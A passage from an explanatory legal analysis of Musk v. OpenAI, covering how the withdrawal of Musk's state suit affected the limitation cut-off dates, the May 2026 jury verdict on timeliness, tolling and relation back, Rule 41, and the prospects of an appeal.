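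### Implied contract, fraud and the claims at trial

The judge then required Musk to choose between implied contract and unjust enrichment, the claim that a defendant has kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. On 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment, so he no longer had to prove an enforceable contract. But he lost his claim that Microsoft had interfered with his contract with OpenAI, which his lawyers conceded in January could not survive without the contract claim.

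The Founding Agreement still had a role in the case. Gonzalez Rogers noted in January that the unjust enrichment claim relied on Musk's allegation that OpenAI had broken the terms of an implied agreement with him. The jury could therefore still hear about the promises of 2015, though Musk was no longer asking it to find that they had formed a contract.

Musk's fraud claims were stronger at that point than Quinn's prediction would suggest. He was now relying mainly on assurances from late 2017 and early 2018, a narrower case than the long con he had alleged in August 2024. Brockman had written in his notes in November 2017 that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a type of for-profit company with a public purpose. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read the notes as showing an intention to deceive. OpenAI replied that Musk could not have relied on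 the assurances, because he had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Gonzalez Rogers left that dispute for trial, noting that Musk had kept giving money until 2020.

Musk dropped the fraud claims in April 2026, before the jury could decide them, most likely because they were hard to prove. He would have had to persuade jurors that he trusted Altman and Brockman during the same period in which he suspected them of tricking him. For breach of charitable trust, he had to show only that OpenAI had accepted his money for a particular purpose and then departed from it, without proving that anyone had lied.

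The remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Microsoft remained a defendant only for allegedly aiding the breach of trust, according to OpenAI's filing of 10 April. Neither the main claim in the state suit, for breach of contract, nor the main claim in the federal suit, for fraud, reached the jury. Of the fifteen claims Musk had brought in August 2024, only unjust enrichment went to trial against the original defendants. The charitable trust claim most resembles the state suit's fiduciary duty claim, which was based on California's fundraising statute. That claim had attracted little notice, and Irell & Manella had set it out in less than two pages. San Francisco Superior Court could have heard every claim that reached the jury.

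## How the withdrawal affected the later case

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for about two hours. Their verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it that day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies without the jury, and the clerk interrupted Musk's damages expert an hour into his testimony to say that the jury had reached a verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

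The verdict form had eight questions. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors ticked "yes" on two of them, finding that the statute of limitations barred the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They skipped the rest, as the instructions required. They therefore did not decide whether Altman or Brockman had breached a trust or whether Microsoft had helped, and they did not consider OpenAI's defences of laches (an unreasonable delay that harms the defendant) and unclean hands (misconduct by the plaintiff connected with his claim). Daily Journal wrote that the jury never got past the first question, but MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) also reports two answers.

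### The three cut-off dates

Changing courts did not shorten the time Musk had to sue, because federal courts apply California's limitation periods to claims under California law. FindLaw explained that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. But because he had withdrawn the state case, the court counted back from the date he filed the federal one.

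*Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) gives the cut-off date for the charitable trust claim as 5 August 2021, three years before Musk filed the federal suit. Unjust enrichment has a two-year limit, so its cut-off would be 5 August 2022. The summary in MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives August 2021 for every claim against the OpenAI defendants, which seems to leave out the shorter limit. It gives November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, because Musk did not add Microsoft until he amended the suit on 14 November 2024.

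The charitable trust claim also dates from that amendment, yet the court counted back from August, probably because of relation back. This rule gives a later claim the filing date of the original complaint if both arise from the same events. It rarely applies to newly added defendants, which would explain Microsoft's separate date.

Musk filed the state suit 158 days before the federal one. The state suit was pending for 103 days, and he refiled in federal court 55 days after withdrawing it. The table shows what the cut-off dates would have been if the court had counted from the state suit, or had credited him with only the 103 days.

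| Claim | Time allowed | Counted from the federal filing | Counted from 29 February 2024 | Federal date with 103 days' credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2021 | End of February 2021 | 24 April 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2022 | End of February 2022 | 24 April 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2021 | None: Microsoft was not a defendant | None: Microsoft was not a defendant |

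### How the question reached a jury

Before trial, OpenAI sought summary judgment partly on the ground that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI (2025) argued that the limitation period starts when a plaintiff learns facts that ought to make him suspicious, even if he does not yet know that he has been wronged. It therefore dated the fraud claims from September 2017, when by his own account Musk suspected Altman and Brockman, or from 2019 at the latest. It dated the unjust enrichment claim from his last payment. OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to bring the charitable trust claim and that his gifts had not created a trust. It did not argue in this motion that the trust claim was late, although this was the main claim it later defeated on timeliness.

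Gonzalez Rogers rejected the timeliness arguments in January 2026. Quoting an earlier decision, she wrote in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that a party trying to win on this issue before trial has "an extremely difficult burden", because a jury normally decides when someone should have noticed a fraud. Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he had not understood how much until 2023, when it announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft.

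Musk had some support for this. When Altman told him about the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, Altman wrote that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had also told Musk that OpenAI had set the cap on investors' profits "north of $250 billion" and moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. She ruled only that a reasonable jury could decide either way, so the quick verdict in May does not contradict her ruling.

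At trial, OpenAI had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before 5 August 2021. If OpenAI proved this, Musk could still save the claim under the delayed discovery rule. Deepak Subburam, who used an AI-assisted process to draft arguments for both sides, quotes the rule in his blog post *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (2026). Under that wording, Musk had to show that he did not know of facts that would have made a reasonable person suspicious, and that he could not have discovered them with reasonable diligence. Swift and Miller reported that the jury found Musk "knew" about OpenAI's conduct before the cut-off date. That slightly overstates the finding, because good reason for suspicion would have been enough.

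The defence relied on what Musk had seen and written years earlier. Altman had sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary on 31 August 2018 (Subburam dates it to 2019). In March 2019, after press reports about the subsidiary, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Microsoft made its first investment that July. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

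Russell Cohen, who represented Microsoft, ended his closing argument by telling the jurors to "just remember the tweet", according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Musk answered some of this in his testimony. He said that a company with capped profits did not violate the nonprofit's goal, and that Altman had texted him after the 2020 post to say that OpenAI was keeping to its mission. But that reassurance was less useful to Musk's case because he had already said in public that OpenAI was captured.

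### Whether the lost time mattered

If the jurors relied on the 2020 post, the three-year deadline for the charitable trust claim passed in September 2023, five months before Musk filed the state suit on 29 February 2024. The term sheet, the subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment are older than the post. On any of this evidence, Musk would have lost the claim even if the court had used the state suit's filing date.

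The jurors did not record what they relied on, however. The 158 days could have changed the result only if the decisive event fell between the end of February and 5 August 2021. One important event in that period was Microsoft's investment of another $2 billion in March 2021, which gave it the right to receive up to $12 billion back and wider rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. A juror might have accepted Musk's view that the capped-profit company of 2019 was harmless and thought that the harm began with this second investment. If the cut-off date had been in February 2021, that juror would have had to find that the claim was filed in time.

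This is possible but unlikely. Gonzalez Rogers listed the evidence of what Musk had learned about OpenAI and when, and none of it dates from those five months. She also cited no evidence that he knew of the March 2021 investment when it happened. When the defence lawyers described their case afterwards, they stressed the 2020 post and Musk's early knowledge that OpenAI would need billions of dollars. The lost time almost certainly made no difference to the charitable trust claim.

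The withdrawal made even less difference to the unjust enrichment claim. Jurors who thought Musk had reason to be suspicious before August 2021 would hardly have decided that he had none by the end of February 2022. OpenAI also argued that the two-year limit ran from his last payment, on 14 September 2020. In that case it would have expired in September 2022, long before either suit.

Musk's choice of claims probably mattered more than the delay. California allows four years to sue on a written contract, and contract was the main claim in the state suit. For a suit filed in February 2024, the cut-off was the end of February 2020, about seven months before Musk's post about Microsoft. OpenAI could still have argued that any breach began with the 2019 subsidiary, and Musk would have needed a written contract, which he had trouble producing. He still had the longer period after withdrawing,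 because he pleaded contract again in August 2024, but he lost it when the contract claims dropped out of the federal suit.

### Tolling and relation back

Musk could have tried to keep the February filing date by staying in state court in San Francisco and amending his complaint to add the charitable trust claim. He would have had a decent argument that the new claim related back to the original complaint, and so should be treated as filed in February, because it overlapped heavily with his fiduciary duty claim. But relation back works only within a single case, so once he dismissed the state suit, nothing he filed in federal court could relate back to it.

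The remaining possibility was tolling, which pauses the limitation period. California does not normally pause the period while a lawsuit is pending if the plaintiff later dismisses it without prejudice. In *Wood v. Elling Corp.* (1977), a court had dismissed the plaintiffs' earlier suit because they had not pursued it diligently, and the California Supreme Court refused to deduct the time that suit had been pending. Musk could therefore sue again, but he got no extra time to do so.

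The exception is equitable tolling, which judges developed to protect people who reasonably pursue one remedy before another. The plaintiff must have given the defendant timely notice of the claim and acted reasonably and in good faith, and the delay must not have harmed the defence. In *McDonald v. Antelope Valley Community College District* (2008), the same court allowed tolling for time spent on an employer's internal complaint procedure. It also held that a person who abandons the procedure does not automatically lose tolling, though a court may consider the abandonment.

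Musk could have met two of these conditions fairly easily. OpenAI had known about the dispute since February 2024, and it could hardly claim to have lost witnesses or documents because of a delay of a few months. Showing that he had acted reasonably would have been harder. No court had refused to hear his case, and a judge could easily have seen the withdrawal as tactical, particularly if she believed the *Vanity Fair* account of Toberoff's advice.

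Even a successful tolling argument would have gained Musk little. Tolling would have covered the 103 days when the state suit was pending, but probably not the 55 days when he had no case pending. The cut-off date would then have moved to 24 April 2021, still after Microsoft's March investment, so tolling would not have helped him even with the juror who dated the harm to that investment.

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI counted the limitations periods back from August 2024 and cited neither case. Gonzalez Rogers also counted from August in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, without mentioning tolling or the state suit. The verdict form used the same date, so if Musk ever asked for credit for his time in state court, he did not get it. He had little reason to ask, because he said he discovered the wrong in 2022 or 2023. If the jury had believed that he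 learned of it after 5 August 2022, both claims would have been in time without any credit.

### Costs, a second dismissal and OpenAI's counterclaims

The withdrawal also made it harder for Musk to drop the federal suit. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can end a case by filing a notice before the defendant answers or moves for summary judgment, and can normally sue again. But if he has already dismissed a state or federal case that included the same claim, a second dismissal by notice counts as a decision against him on the merits. Musk's dismissal of the San Francisco case counted as the first. He never tried to end the federal suit by notice, so the rule was not applied. He dropped individual claims, but the case continued.

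If a plaintiff dismisses a case and then brings the same claim against the same defendant, Rule 41 also lets a federal judge order him to pay the costs of the first case and halt the second until he does. Neither Gonzalez Rogers's January order nor the reports of the verdict mention OpenAI asking for this. The sum would have been trivial compared with the billions in dispute, and OpenAI would have had to show that the new claims were the same as the old ones. Toberoff denied that they were.

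OpenAI brought counterclaims against Musk in 2025 for unfair competition and interfering with its prospective business relationships. In January 2026 it publicly called the federal suit "part of his ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Dropping the state suit and refiling it in a larger form fits that description well enough, but it would be a weak basis for damages because California law protects people from most liability for filing a lawsuit, even a bad one. Gonzalez Rogers's brief description of the counterclaims does not mention the state suit. She later refused Musk's request to dismiss them and left them for the second phase of the case.

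### The appeal

Soon after the verdict, Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told Daily Journal that the decision was "a substantive one". Musk is right that the jury did not clear Altman and Brockman of anything, but the question of timing overlapped with the merits. Savitt's colleague Sarah Eddy told The American Lawyer that the defence used largely the same evidence to show that the claims were late and that they had no merit. That evidence was that Musk had known for years that OpenAI would need a for-profit arm.

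Musk could not appeal immediately without the court's permission. A party must normally wait for a final judgment on the whole case, and the second phase, with the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, was still unresolved. Musk therefore asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early, which OpenAI opposed. As of 22 May 2026, that request and OpenAI's request to dismiss the remaining claims against it were both pending, though later rulings may have changed this. If Musk had stayed in state court with his five original claims, no antitrust phase would have delayed an appeal.

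Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims solely because they were filed too late, so any appeal on those claims has to overcome that finding. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such decisions can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance" because the rule is usually clear. The three-year limit is clear, but the date on which Musk should have become suspicious is a matter of judgment. An appeal is still difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers had adopted the jury's finding as her own.

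Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the judge had applied the wrong legal test. He argued at trial that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft's new investment removed the caps on profits. If the Ninth Circuit agreed that the law required the limitations period to start then, both of his 2024 lawsuits would have been in time. The state suit is unlikely to help him, because appeals courts do not usually consider arguments that a party failed to make at trial, and 103 days of tolling would still leave the cut-off date seven months after his post about Microsoft.
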